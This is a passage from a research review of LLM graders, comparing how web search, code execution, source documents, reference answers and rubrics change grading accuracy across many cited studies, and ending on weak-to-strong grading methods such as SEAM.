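- **Long factual answers (100 pairs).** GPT-4o mini wrote both answers, and the researchers put one to three factual errors into one of them.
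- **Competition programming (310 pairs).** Each pair has a correct solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4.
- **School mathematics (116 pairs).** GPT-4o had failed all of these problems. Each pair has the correct solution and GPT-4o's wrong one.

They also used RewardMATH, an existing set of 483 mathematics problems. Chance is 50% on all of these sets.

| Task | Grader | Without tools | With tools |
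|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, plain prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, plain prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

On long factual answers, search raised the plain GPT-4o grader's accuracy by 18 percentage points, and a more detailed prompt alone raised it by 15. Among other things, that prompt tells the grader to write its own answer first, which probably helped because GPT-4o already knew most of the facts. One answer it had to grade, for example, said the Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine storeys instead of eight. With the detailed prompt, adding search raised accuracy by only two more points. This is a good reason to try a better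 prompt before paying for searches, but it is little evidence about a grader that never learned the facts.

The gains were clearest in programming. Without tools, all the graders did worse than chance because they tended to prefer GPT-4's broken solutions to the correct ones. Findeis and colleagues suspect this is because models favour text like their own. Running the code largely corrected the preference.

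Results on mathematics were mixed. The tools helped on RewardMATH, but on the 116 school problems the graders with tools reached only about 56%, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools beat them all. Findeis and colleagues did not test why. The most likely reason is that they chose school problems GPT-4o had failed, and GPT-4o was also the model using the tools in the main graders. A code interpreter will do the arithmetic correctly, but the model first has to turn the problem into a program, and if it misunderstands the problem the same way again, the program will repeat the mistake. The RewardMATH pairs were not filtered this way, and each wrong solution was picked at random from nine for that problem.

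The fixed steps also mattered. When the researchers gave GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without the routing and the separate checks, it did no better than without tools. With the detailed prompt, it often failed to give a verdict in the required format. But routing can also go wrong. In nine of the 30 wrong verdicts the researchers examined on general chat and safety questions, the grader had used the wrong tool. In some cases it fact-checked the replies to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one, when it should have chosen the refusal.

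### The same small graders with and without search

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tests weak graders more directly. Four small models graded short answers to general-knowledge questions, 2,000 from each of four sets. They graded each answer twice, once from memory and once with the top three web results for the question. The question itself was the search query, so the graders did not have to write one or split anything into claims.

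Search raised grading accuracy in all 32 combinations of grader, answering model and question set. The gains were largest on PopQA, a set with many questions about little-known people and works. When the answers came from Qwen3-8B, accuracy on PopQA rose from 47% to 84% for Qwen3-4B, from 44% to 88% for Qwen3-8B, from 65% to 88% for Qwen3-14B and from 68% to 88% for Llama 3.1 8B. Without search, Qwen3-8B did worse than random guessing at grading its own answers. Another small model labeled each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference, so some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the labels.

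In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, reported in *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025), the grader wrote its own search query, summarised the results, considered what was still missing and searched again. For part of the experiment, three graduate researchers marked the answers to questions from two sets. When GPT-4o mini graded its own answers on one of these sets, HotpotQA, its agreement with the human majority rose from a kappa of 0.38 without search to 0.70 with it. In one case, a model named Erica Campbell as the singer of a television theme song. Graders without search accepted this, while the grader with search found that the singer was Melonie Daniels.

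Search helped less where graders already knew the answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, search changed Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by no more than two points, whichever of the three models had written the answers it graded.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for graders that can act in an environment. The grader decides whether an AI agent completed a task, and it may browse the web, open files, query a database or inspect a document in an office program. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 records of agents attempting them. Access to the environment raised the average F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The best grader without access, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1. Some of the largest gains came from office tasks, where the grader could open the finished file. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse with access on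 tasks that involved organising files, falling from 69.8 to 62.7.

The web research tasks are closer to fact-checking. In this table, "deep" tasks need several steps of research, and "wide" tasks need a long list of items.

| Grader and task | Wrong items accepted, without → with tools | Right items rejected, without → with tools | Balanced accuracy, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, deep | 39% → 37% | 38% → 28% | 0.62 → 0.68 |
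| DeepSeek-V3.2, deep | 21% → 36% | 49% → 17% | 0.65 → 0.73 |
| GPT-5 mini, wide | 40% → 18% | 37% → 41% | 0.62 → 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, wide | 44% → 41% | 30% → 17% | 0.63 → 0.71 |

Balanced accuracy rose by 0.06 to 0.09 in each case, a real but moderate improvement. The gains look less even in the F1 scores that Shi and colleagues report. DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 rose from 62.9 to 82.1 on the deep tasks, but the published error rates imply that about 66% of those items were right, so a grader that passed everything would have scored about 80. Without web access, DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected half of the right items. With it, the model no longer rejected so many, but it also accepted more of the wrong ones.

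### Evidence from specialised subjects

These comparisons cover general knowledge, mathematics, code and computer tasks, and their results may not carry over to medicine, law, finance or science. There is little comparable evidence in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reviews 134 studies, only six of which gave the grader retrieved material. In one of the six, the grader used reference ranges for laboratory tests to check diagnoses. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that eight of 49 studies used retrieval. Studies that used retrieval may not have tested the same grader without it.

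In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a study from the company Augnito (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote clinical notes from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. A grader then looked for claims that the conversations did not support. The first version of the grader flagged 35.2% of claims, while human annotators flagged 10.4%. It had been rejecting ordinary medical rewording and reasonable inferences. The second version could look up medical terms, diagnoses and drug names in a knowledge base, and it flagged 9.1%.

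The experiment doesn't show how much the lookup contributed, because the researchers added the knowledge base and rewrote the prompt at the same time. The grader could now look up, for example, that Glucophage and metformin are the same drug. But in the new prompt, the researchers instructed it to accept reasonable clinical inferences and to treat brand names and generic names as equivalent. The similar totals also don't show that the grader and the human annotators flagged the same claims.

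For science, the closest evidence is about answering questions rather than grading. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) reports that, with good retrieval, small models came close to larger ones on questions about research papers. Longer and noisier passages hurt the small models more than the larger ones.

### Where retrieval breaks down

Sometimes a search does not find a page with the answer. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, built a collection of 500,000 passages, about 2% of English Wikipedia. The best search method placed a passage containing the answer among its top five results for only 16.3% of questions. For 500 questions from PopQA, no method found any passage containing the answer. The open web is much larger, which is probably why searching it helped the graders so much on PopQA. Searching a company's private policies or a paywalled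 legal database may be more like searching Pandey's collection. Some answers, like the medians in the solar-cell test, are not on any page.

A grader may also not know what to look for. In the lease case, a search for "IFRS 16 two-year lease" could easily return the twelve-month rule and nothing about the exemption for low-value assets. A grader that has never heard of that exemption has no reason to search for it, and the page it finds will make the wrong answer look right. Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the *SAGE* grader disagreed with people. In 23% of them it had misunderstood the question and written a poor query, and in 15% the evidence was incomplete.

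Even with the right material, the grader has to recognise which part of it matters. Two passages on metformin and kidney function can use almost the same words and differ only in the range they cover. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the web results left the grader less certain than before in 14% to 29% of cases. Shi and colleagues describe a grader that had to decide whether an agent had fixed a bug in a program. The actual bug was a wrong number in one layer of a neural network. The agent had changed something else. The grader read the whole file, hundreds of lines, and spent its effort analysing the agent's change without ever checking the faulty layer. Everything it needed was in the text it had read. (Pages can also be false, or planted to mislead the grader, which is a separate problem.)

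Other questions require applying a rule. Shi and colleagues attributed about 54% of DeepSeek-V3.2's errors on the deep research tasks to wrong reasoning from correct evidence, another 40% to misreading what the tools returned, and about 4% to failing to use a tool. In a simpler task, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The grader found every duplicate and worked out the correct reading of the instruction, then decided that the agent's reading was "defensible and consistent".

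Legal work has many questions of this sort. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave practising lawyers drafts for 30 legal tasks, written by one model at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' judgments matched the intended order closely when they compared two drafts at a time (average rank correlation 0.908), but only weakly when they scored drafts against a detailed checklist (0.150). AI graders showed the same pattern. The differences between good and mediocre drafts were apparently hard to list as separate points, and a grader that looks up single facts would probably miss many of them too.

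### Do weaker graders gain more?

Early research on question answering suggested that retrieval helps most with rare facts, and that small models have the most to gain because they remember fewer of those facts. We can check whether this also holds for grading by comparing the four graders in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. These are their accuracies, averaged over the four question sets.

| Grader | Qwen3-8B's answers, no search | Qwen3-8B's answers, search | Llama 3.1 70B's answers, no search | Llama 3.1 70B's answers, search |
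|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.3% | 75.8% | 65.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 81.8% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 81.5% | 65.8% | 73.3% |

On Qwen3-8B's answers, the two graders that were weakest without search gained 20 and 25 points of accuracy, while the other two gained about 13 to 15. With search, Qwen3-8B was nearly as accurate as Qwen3-14B, which was 11 points ahead without it. But a weak grader has more errors to correct. Search removed about 46% of Qwen3-4B's errors and 45% of Qwen3-14B's, so the smallest and largest graders benefited about equally in proportion to their errors.

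The results for Llama 3.1 70B matter more for supervising strong models, because every grader was far smaller than the model it graded. All four graders gained only about 7 to 8 points and ended up less accurate than they were on Qwen3-8B's answers. Badshah and colleagues say the larger model's answers were harder to grade because they were more varied and required more knowledge. A stronger model probably also makes fewer obvious mistakes that a quick search would expose.

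Pandey's results on question answering are much less encouraging. He gave small models a passage that contained the correct answer. A model with seven billion parameters then correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it could not answer alone. It also failed about 42% of the questions it had answered correctly without the passage. If graders behaved like this, search would make weak ones less accurate overall.

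They might not, for several reasons. Pandey required an exact match with the expected wording, and counting near matches would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. He also chose passages by looking for the answer's words, so some may have contained those words without answering the question. Most importantly, a grader only has to decide whether the passage agrees with the answer it is grading. That may explain how Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than Pandey's model, reached 84% on PopQA.

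Weak graders may also be less likely to catch up with stronger ones when they have to do more of the search themselves. In the *SAGE* experiments, the same model wrote the queries, summarised the results, planned further searches and gave the verdict. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, search raised the average kappa of the weakest grader, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 0.22 to 0.60. GPT-4o mini rose from 0.37 to 0.82, so the gap between them grew. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, where the program did the searching, the weaker graders mostly caught up.

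### Searching only when unsure

Looking up every answer is slow and expensive, so Badshah and colleagues also let the grader search only when it was uncertain. They measured uncertainty from p, the probability that the grader gave to "true" as its verdict:

U = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

U is highest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If U is below a first threshold, the grader's verdict stands. Otherwise the grader reads the web results and tries again, and a second threshold determines whether the new verdict stands or a person grades the answer. The researchers set both thresholds on a sample of answers with known labels, about a thousand in the main tests. They chose the pair that accepted the most verdicts while keeping a statistical upper bound on the error rate below a chosen limit. That bound holds only for thresholds fixed in advance, and choosing the best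 of many pairs weakens it. Still, the average error rate stayed within the limit in every test, and again in a repeat about three months later, when the search engine returned many different pages.

If at most 20% of its verdicts were allowed to be wrong, Qwen3-8B could grade 7% of its own answers to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from memory. With search it could grade 82%. Qwen3-4B rose only from 1% to 14%, because even with search its verdicts on that set were right 71% of the time, and its uncertainty was a poor guide to which verdicts were right. When the answers came from Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the four graders could grade only 51% of them, leaving the rest for people to grade.

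## Which background material does a grader need, and how much of it?

When a grader with web access gives a wrong verdict, the error may come from the search or the grader. Kumar and colleagues removed the search. They had the same model grade the same answers with and without the text that the answers had to be consistent with, and kept the rest of the prompt unchanged. They used seven public datasets, so they did not have to decide themselves which answers were wrong.

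All three researchers work at Hosho, a company. Before each planned run, they wrote down a prediction, usually with a numerical threshold. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met their threshold, and 50 were at least right about the direction. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from a theory of control systems failed. They kept the record in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm that they wrote the predictions before the runs.

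### A document or a better grader?

The graders were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash. Each grader read 1,100 claims from 11 collections and judged whether a particular document supported each one. Without the document, their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, only a little better than chance. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The document therefore raised balanced accuracy by about 0.2, while using a more expensive grader raised it by at most about 0.02.

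This test is hard for a grader without the document, because the labels record whether the document supports the claim, and a true claim may have no support in it. General knowledge therefore helps little. If the grader only had to decide whether a claim was true, it would score higher without the document on subjects it knew, and the document would add less.

Kumar and colleagues also used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that assistants wrote from supplied passages or data, in which people marked the errors. Here the grader had to find and quote each error, and its scores are given as F1.

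| Grader | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Opus without the source did worse than Gemini Flash with it, but Opus also gained the most from the source, 0.26 against 0.14 for Gemini Flash. Locating an error is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict, and a strong grader apparently gets more out of the same text. So the source did not bring a cheap grader level with an expensive one on this task, though it nearly did on the 1,100 claims.

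Giving the grader the source doesn't always help. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 kinds of error by where the evidence for them lies. The source raised the share of errors found by an average of 21 percentage points when the evidence lay entirely outside the answer, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence lay entirely within the answer. The clearest losses were on translations from English into German and Russian, where the researchers suspect that the English text drew the grader's attention away from faults in the German or Russian. The source made almost no difference to summaries of long documents (0.689 without it and 0.700 with it), apparently because the grader couldn't use so much text.

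For some tasks, the grader doesn't have to be a general language model. One system uses a small entailment model, which only judges whether one statement follows from another, and combines its outputs into a graph that links each claim to its evidence. On 390 RAGTruth answers, it found 92.7% of the errors, against 91.5% for Gemini Flash given the same source, and raised fewer false alarms. But it treats paraphrases as unsupported. On 200 pairs of summaries, it flagged 96% of the bad ones and 92% of the good ones.

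### When a reference answer helps

Many developers already have a reference answer for each test question, and it is much shorter than a source document. Kumar and colleagues tested whether a reference answer could replace the source, using Gemini Flash as the grader. One test used 500 pairs of answers to questions that each have a single correct answer. The other used sentences from 310 news summaries, with a human-written summary of the same article as the reference. They measured the grader's balanced accuracy.

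| What the grader saw besides the answer | Single-answer questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reference nor source | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Reference only | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source only | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Both | about 0.90 | 0.618 |

On the single-answer questions, the grader did better with the reference than with the source. It rejected about 4% of right answers with the reference, against 15% with the source, but was only slightly better at catching wrong ones (88% against 85%). Part of this advantage arises because a right answer repeats the reference and is easy to recognise. The researchers added this exploratory test after their planned ones, but two repeats gave almost the same scores.

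On the news summaries, the reference didn't help the grader on its own, and adding it to the article made the grader worse. The grader rejected 80% of the correct sentences when it had neither text, 31% when it had only the article, and 70% when it had both. It caught a few more of the wrong sentences with both texts than with the article alone (93% against 84%), but mainly because it rejected most sentences, correct or not.

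Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that a reference summary is only one of many acceptable summaries. Suppose an article reports that a factory fire started in a storeroom and injured four people. If the reference covers only the injuries, a grader that checks another summary against it will find no support for a sentence about the storeroom, even though that sentence is faithful to the article.

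That doesn't explain why the grader failed to check the article when it had both. The researchers suggest that the grader compared two short texts of the same kind because doing so is easier than finding the relevant passage in a long one, but they did not test this explanation separately. The finding comes from one dataset and one grader, although it held in three runs.

References can still be useful on open-ended tasks. According to *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), existing prompts that include a reference give the grader little guidance on how to use it and improve only modestly on grading without one. The paper's own prompts tell the grader to pick whichever of two answers is closer to the reference in quality and content, while still following the original instruction. Choosing the better of two answers differs from checking whether each sentence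 is faithful to an article. A reference can show what a good answer looks like even if it omits some facts that a good answer might mention.

The lease question falls between these cases, because its figures are fixed but the key covers only one of the two acceptable treatments.

Even the question can act as a kind of reference. When Kumar and colleagues hid the question on single-answer items and showed the grader only the answer, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790, though they had expected it to fall. The grader rejected 54% of the right answers when it saw the question and 20% when it didn't. They suggest that the question led the grader to think of its own answer and use that as the key, much as Krumdick and colleagues' graders did when the prompt contained the grader's own wrong answer. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is not certain.

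### What counts as enough

In the house extension example, the assistant replied that it could not estimate the cost from its passages. That reply is correct if the passages contain no cost information, but wrong if they give a price range. A grader that sees only the reply must give the same verdict in both cases, because it cannot tell them apart. Context is *sufficient* when it lets the grader distinguish cases that deserve different verdicts.

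Kumar and colleagues state the condition formally. Let w be the full material, y an answer, a(y, w) the verdict that y deserves given w, and h(w) whatever the grader sees of the material. The context is sufficient if

h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every answer y.

If two versions of the material look the same to the grader, every answer must deserve the same verdict under both. This condition sets no required length, and it allows a developer to leave out anything that could not change a verdict.

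The Korean fire-safety rules in *Beyond Case Law* are a good example. A floor counts as "windowless" if its openings total no more than 1/30 of its floor area, and a windowless floor needs extra equipment such as sprinklers. Suppose a floor has 33.5 m² of openings. It measures 1,020 m² to the outer faces of its walls and 990 m² to their centrelines. (These numbers are invented.) A model answers that the floor is windowless, because 1/30 of 1,020 m² is 34 m².

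Article 2 of the fire-safety decree defines a windowless floor. It gives the 1/30 limit and specifies how large an opening has to be and where in the wall it has to sit. For the floor area, it only refers to a decree on buildings, so a grader could read all of Article 2 and still not know whether the limit here is 34 m² or 33 m². One sentence in the buildings decree defines floor area as the area enclosed by the centrelines of the walls, which makes the limit 33 m². The openings exceed it, so the model's answer is wrong.

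That single sentence is enough context for grading this answer, as long as a label identifies the rule it belongs to. If an answer counted openings too small to qualify, the grader would also need the size limit in Article 2. The context a grader needs therefore depends on the answer as well as the question.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known work on this idea, is about answering questions. It defines a sufficient context as one that contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient.

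A grader can sometimes manage with less context than it would need to answer the question itself. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, but it is enough to reject "Japan". It is insufficient only when the grader has to decide between France and the United States. Joren and colleagues' definition also differs from what a grader needs because it counts a context as sufficient even if the answer it contains is false. They wanted a test that works when nobody knows the right answer. A grader that relies on a context with a false answer will give a wrong verdict that the context supports.

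Two of Joren and colleagues' findings probably carry over to grading. Smaller models such as Mistral 3 and Gemma 2 often gave a wrong answer, or none, even when the context was sufficient. All the large models they tested declined to answer less often once they had any context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without context and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is welcome, because the context often contained the answer, but the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the context was insufficient. A grader given only part of the relevant rule may likewise issue a confident verdict when it should abstain.

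*Beyond Case Law* tested this kind of gap, again with models that answer questions. Each of its 3,395 multiple-choice questions needed two linked documents. Five models got 79% to 86% right when they had both. When the researchers withheld one document, the correct response was "cannot be determined", which GPT-4o chose 72% of the time and the four smaller models chose 43% to 54% of the time. Further training on legal texts made two of the smaller models more accurate when they had both documents, but less likely to notice when one was missing.

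It would help to have a model check the context before grading begins. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro could tell sufficient from insufficient context with 93% accuracy, though on only 115 examples. A cheaper model did much worse in a different test. Von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, asked GPT-4o mini whether retrieved passages could answer questions that each needed two particular paragraphs. It recognised 77% of the cases in which both paragraphs were there, but also approved 17% to 19% of the others. Since the search had found both paragraphs for only about a fifth of the questions, roughly half of the contexts that GPT-4o mini approved were incomplete by this measure. (Some of them may have contained the answer in another paragraph.)

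### How much of the source

If whether background material is sufficient doesn't depend on its length, a grader should be able to do without most of a source document. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 166 RAGTruth answers, 33 of which had no errors. For each claim in an answer, they picked the three nearest sentences in the source, which came to about 11% of the text.

| What the grader saw | Errors found | Unfounded complaints per error-free answer |
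|---|---|---|
| The whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Only the nearest sentences | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| The whole source, numbered, with a citation required for each complaint | 92.2% | 2.88 |
| A graph of claims and evidence, written out as text | 97.9% | 18.39 |

With only the nearest 11% of the source, the grader still found 98% of the errors it had found with the full source, but it made slightly more false rejects. The researchers had predicted no increase in false rejects, so the test failed by their own standard.

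The 98% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a grader that objects to most of what it reads will catch many real errors by accident. When the grader saw everything except the nearest sentences, it still found 87% of the errors, but its unfounded complaints nearly tripled. They rose only slightly when it saw nothing but the nearest sentences, and this difference is better evidence of those sentences' value than the 98%.

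Requiring a citation was the easiest improvement. When the grader had to cite a numbered sentence of the source for every complaint, its unfounded complaints fell by about a seventh, to roughly 95 instead of 111 over the 33 error-free answers. This was a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A grader can also cite the wrong sentence. In the lease case, it could reject the correct $7,875 and cite the twelve-month rule, which is in the standard but does not decide the matter.

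*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) also requires graders to support their scores with evidence from the text. Across four benchmarks, its method agreed better with human scores in most settings tested. But the method fixes the rubric and adjusts the scores to the human scale as well, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the evidence.

Processing the source before grading worked less well. The graph in the table's last row came from the entailment system that had matched Gemini Flash on RAGTruth, but Gemini Flash made more than five times as many unfounded complaints when it received the graph as text. When a grader had to restate the source in its own words before judging summaries of long documents, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, although most of the restatements were faithful. It seems safer to give a grader the relevant sentences unchanged than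 a graph or paraphrase of them.

Adding irrelevant documents did little harm as long as the grader also had the right source. On a set of 250 answers with errors, the grader found 92.3% of the errors with the source alone, 90.3% when the researchers added two irrelevant documents, 88.7% with five and 87.3% with ten. A developer who is unsure which document matters can therefore include several, at least up to the number tested here.

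Giving the grader only the wrong source was much worse. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the source with one that belonged to a different answer, the grader found 76% of the errors, up from 61% with no source. But its unfounded complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, while the true source reduced them to 7.5. The grader flagged more statements, both right and wrong, because it was comparing them with a text on another subject, which supported almost none of them. Unfounded complaints matter more when the model under review revises its work to satisfy the grader, because it will then change things that were right.

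### Explaining a single term

Sometimes the background a grader lacks is the meaning of a word. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) studied graders that decide whether a user's request is safe. They collected 194 English requests that use slang or refer to events from after July 2024, which is close to when the training data for most of the graders ends. People had labelled each request and written a short explanation of the unfamiliar term.

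The explanations raised the average F1 of 13 graders by 0.06, or about 10%. With them, Llama 70B and Cohere's Command A reached about the same level as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, but Qwen3 became slightly worse.

On a further 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of regional terms made no consistent difference. Alloula and colleagues believe most of the graders already knew these terms. They checked this indirectly by counting how often the words in each request occur in large collections of web text. The rarer the words, the more often an explanation changed the verdict. So explanations seem to help mainly when a grader doesn't already know the terms.

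When the researchers in this study shuffled the explanations so that each request came with the wrong one, the graders did about as well as with no explanation. This doesn't contradict Kumar and colleagues' result with the wrong source, because the tasks differ. A grader can easily ignore an explanation of a word that isn't in the request. A grader told to check an answer against a source can't dismiss a wrong source as easily, because its task is to detect a lack of support.

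### Rubrics as compact context

A rubric can include the results of research already done by someone else. For the lease question, it might read: "Accept $7,875 as the expense if the answer uses the low-value exemption. Also accept the ordinary balance-sheet treatment if the figures are correct." The grader gets these two sentences instead of an accounting standard, and they also settle a point that the answer key left open.

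In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Jhen-Ke Lin (2026) tested which part of a rubric matters. A strong model extracted the marking scheme once for each of 24 open-ended questions from national exams in Taiwan. The small GPT-5.6 Luna and the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, then answered the questions and graded all the answers. The choice of grader accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Six more expensive graders gave nearly the same marks.

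Lin then removed parts of the marking scheme for 12 of the questions and used the intraclass correlation to measure how consistent the graders were. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the graders.

| What the grader saw | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
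| Neither | 0.628 |

The detailed criteria made no measurable difference as long as the graders had the official answer. With neither the criteria nor the official answer, the graders disagreed more, the average mark rose by 7.4% of full marks, and reasoning effort, which had hardly mattered before, began to matter. The graders still separated good answers from bad ones as well as before on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out for themselves, but where only the official answer could settle the matter, the spread between answers shrank to about a third of what it had been. Han and colleagues' graders met the same limit on the solar-cell questions.

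The title of Lin's paper slightly overstates the result. The graders were cheap by the standards of 2026 but not weak, and Lin notes that the experiment doesn't show how small a grader could be and still work. The graders gave blank answers zero and official answers nearly full marks, so they could tell the extremes apart, but no human marked the answers, so nobody knows whether the graders marked the ones in between correctly. They also gave all the essays almost the same mark, with or without a rubric, so either the essays were equally good or the graders couldn't judge prose.

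Criteria seem to be worth more when the grader has a source instead of an answer key. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues varied whether the grader saw the question, the source and an explicit statement of what counts as an error. The source accounted for the whole gain in errors found, while the statement removed the most unfounded complaints, about 3.6 per error-free answer. They worked out this division of roles after a broader prediction had failed, so it needs a fresh test. It makes sense, though, because a grader can use the source to check what is true and the statement to judge which departures from the source matter.

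A rubric helps only if the grader applies it, and several studies suggest that graders often don't. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the text of rubrics, without the answers, and found that they could partly predict a grader's verdicts. When the researchers reversed an answer or a criterion, so that the verdict should have changed, graders often kept the old one. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related fault, in which the verdict on one criterion depends on which other criteria the grader is judging at the same time. Asking about each criterion separately would avoid this, but it requires a separate model call for each one.

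Alloula and colleagues found that graders were especially unlikely to apply a standard that differs from what they learned in training. Removing the safety definition from the prompt made almost no difference to accuracy, presumably because the graders had already learned a similar one. When the researchers changed the definition, for example by making every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe, the graders should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts in the multilingual set, but they changed only about 5%. When the prompt used the same changed definitions but called the classes "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", graders followed the changes more than twice as well. So they had understood the definitions, but the word "unsafe" apparently made them return to the standard from their training.

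A grader also can't make up for a missing rubric by writing one. In *RubricBench* (2026), graders gave persistently worse verdicts with their own rubrics than with human-written ones, and extra computing time did not close the gap. We would expect this if a grader leaves out of its rubric the same things it would have overlooked in the answer.

A shared rubric or key can also make graders agree without making them right. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), three Claude models gave the same answer on 97% to 98% of 4,806 checklist decisions. After repeated automatic revision ruined one of the rubrics, all three models failed in the same way and gave identical scores. Similarly, the kappa of 0.88 between the two *Beyond Case Law* raters, who had no legal training, measures how consistently they applied the same material. Whether they were correct depends on the fire agency's official answers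 and on whether a lawyer would have read the statutes the same way.

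## Can a stronger model supply the background?

When nobody is available to write an answer key or a good rubric, a developer can ask a stronger model to write background for the grader. But that model may be the one whose answers need grading, or it may make the same mistakes as the model being graded.

Suppose the developer in the lease case asks the model that gave the balance-sheet answer to explain lease accounting to the grader. It will probably describe the twelve-month rule correctly and leave out the exemption for low-value assets, as it did in its answer. Every sentence of the explanation may be true, but the grader will pass the answer because it agrees with the explanation.

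A grader that fully trusts background from the model under review will pass everything that model writes, so its balanced accuracy will be 0.5, the same as if it had read nothing. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use a strong model's knowledge without letting that model's output determine the verdict.

### A decision tree written by the strong model

*Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called SEAM, in which the grader picks the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot replies. The strong model, Qwen2-7B, knows more but has not been trained on what people prefer. The weak model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, has had that training, so it makes the final decision.

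SEAM is modelled on the fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of checks in order of importance. A doctor deciding whether a patient needs coronary care might look first at one feature of the electrocardiogram, and ask about chest pain only if that feature is normal. For each pair of replies, SEAM works like this:

1. The strong model picks the most relevant of 11 principles, such as "objective", "informative" or "law-abiding".
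2. It compares the two replies in the light of that principle.
3. A program measures how sure the strong model now is about which reply is better.
4. The strong model adds a second principle and writes a new comparison covering both. If it has become less sure, the program goes back and tries another principle. After a second drop at the same level, the search stops.
5. The weak model reads the comparison from the deepest step that made the strong model surer, and picks a reply.

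The score in step 3 is

i = 1 − H, where H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and p is the probability that the strong model gives to the first reply being better. If p is 0.5, the score is 0. If p is 0.9, H is about 0.47 and the score is 0.53. A strong model that is 90% sure of the wrong reply gets the same 0.53. Li and colleagues describe the weak model as choosing from the tree, but in fact a fixed rule chooses for it, based on the strong model's confidence.

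They tested SEAM on 5,000 pairs from each of six datasets. Chance is 50%.

| How the label was produced | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 54.6% |
| Strong model alone | 59.0% |
| Weak model, after the strong model argued for the reply it preferred | 55.9% |
| Weak model, after two strong models argued for opposite replies | 50.5% |
| Weak model, with background from the strong model but no principles or tree | 51.7% |
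| Weak model with SEAM | 60.7% |
| Weak model with SEAM, keeping only half of the pairs | 66.3% |

SEAM improved the weak model's labels by about six points, making them slightly better than the strong model's own. SEAM's 66.3% covers only the pairs with the highest scores, so a fairer comparison is with other methods that discard pairs, the best of which reached 59.7%.

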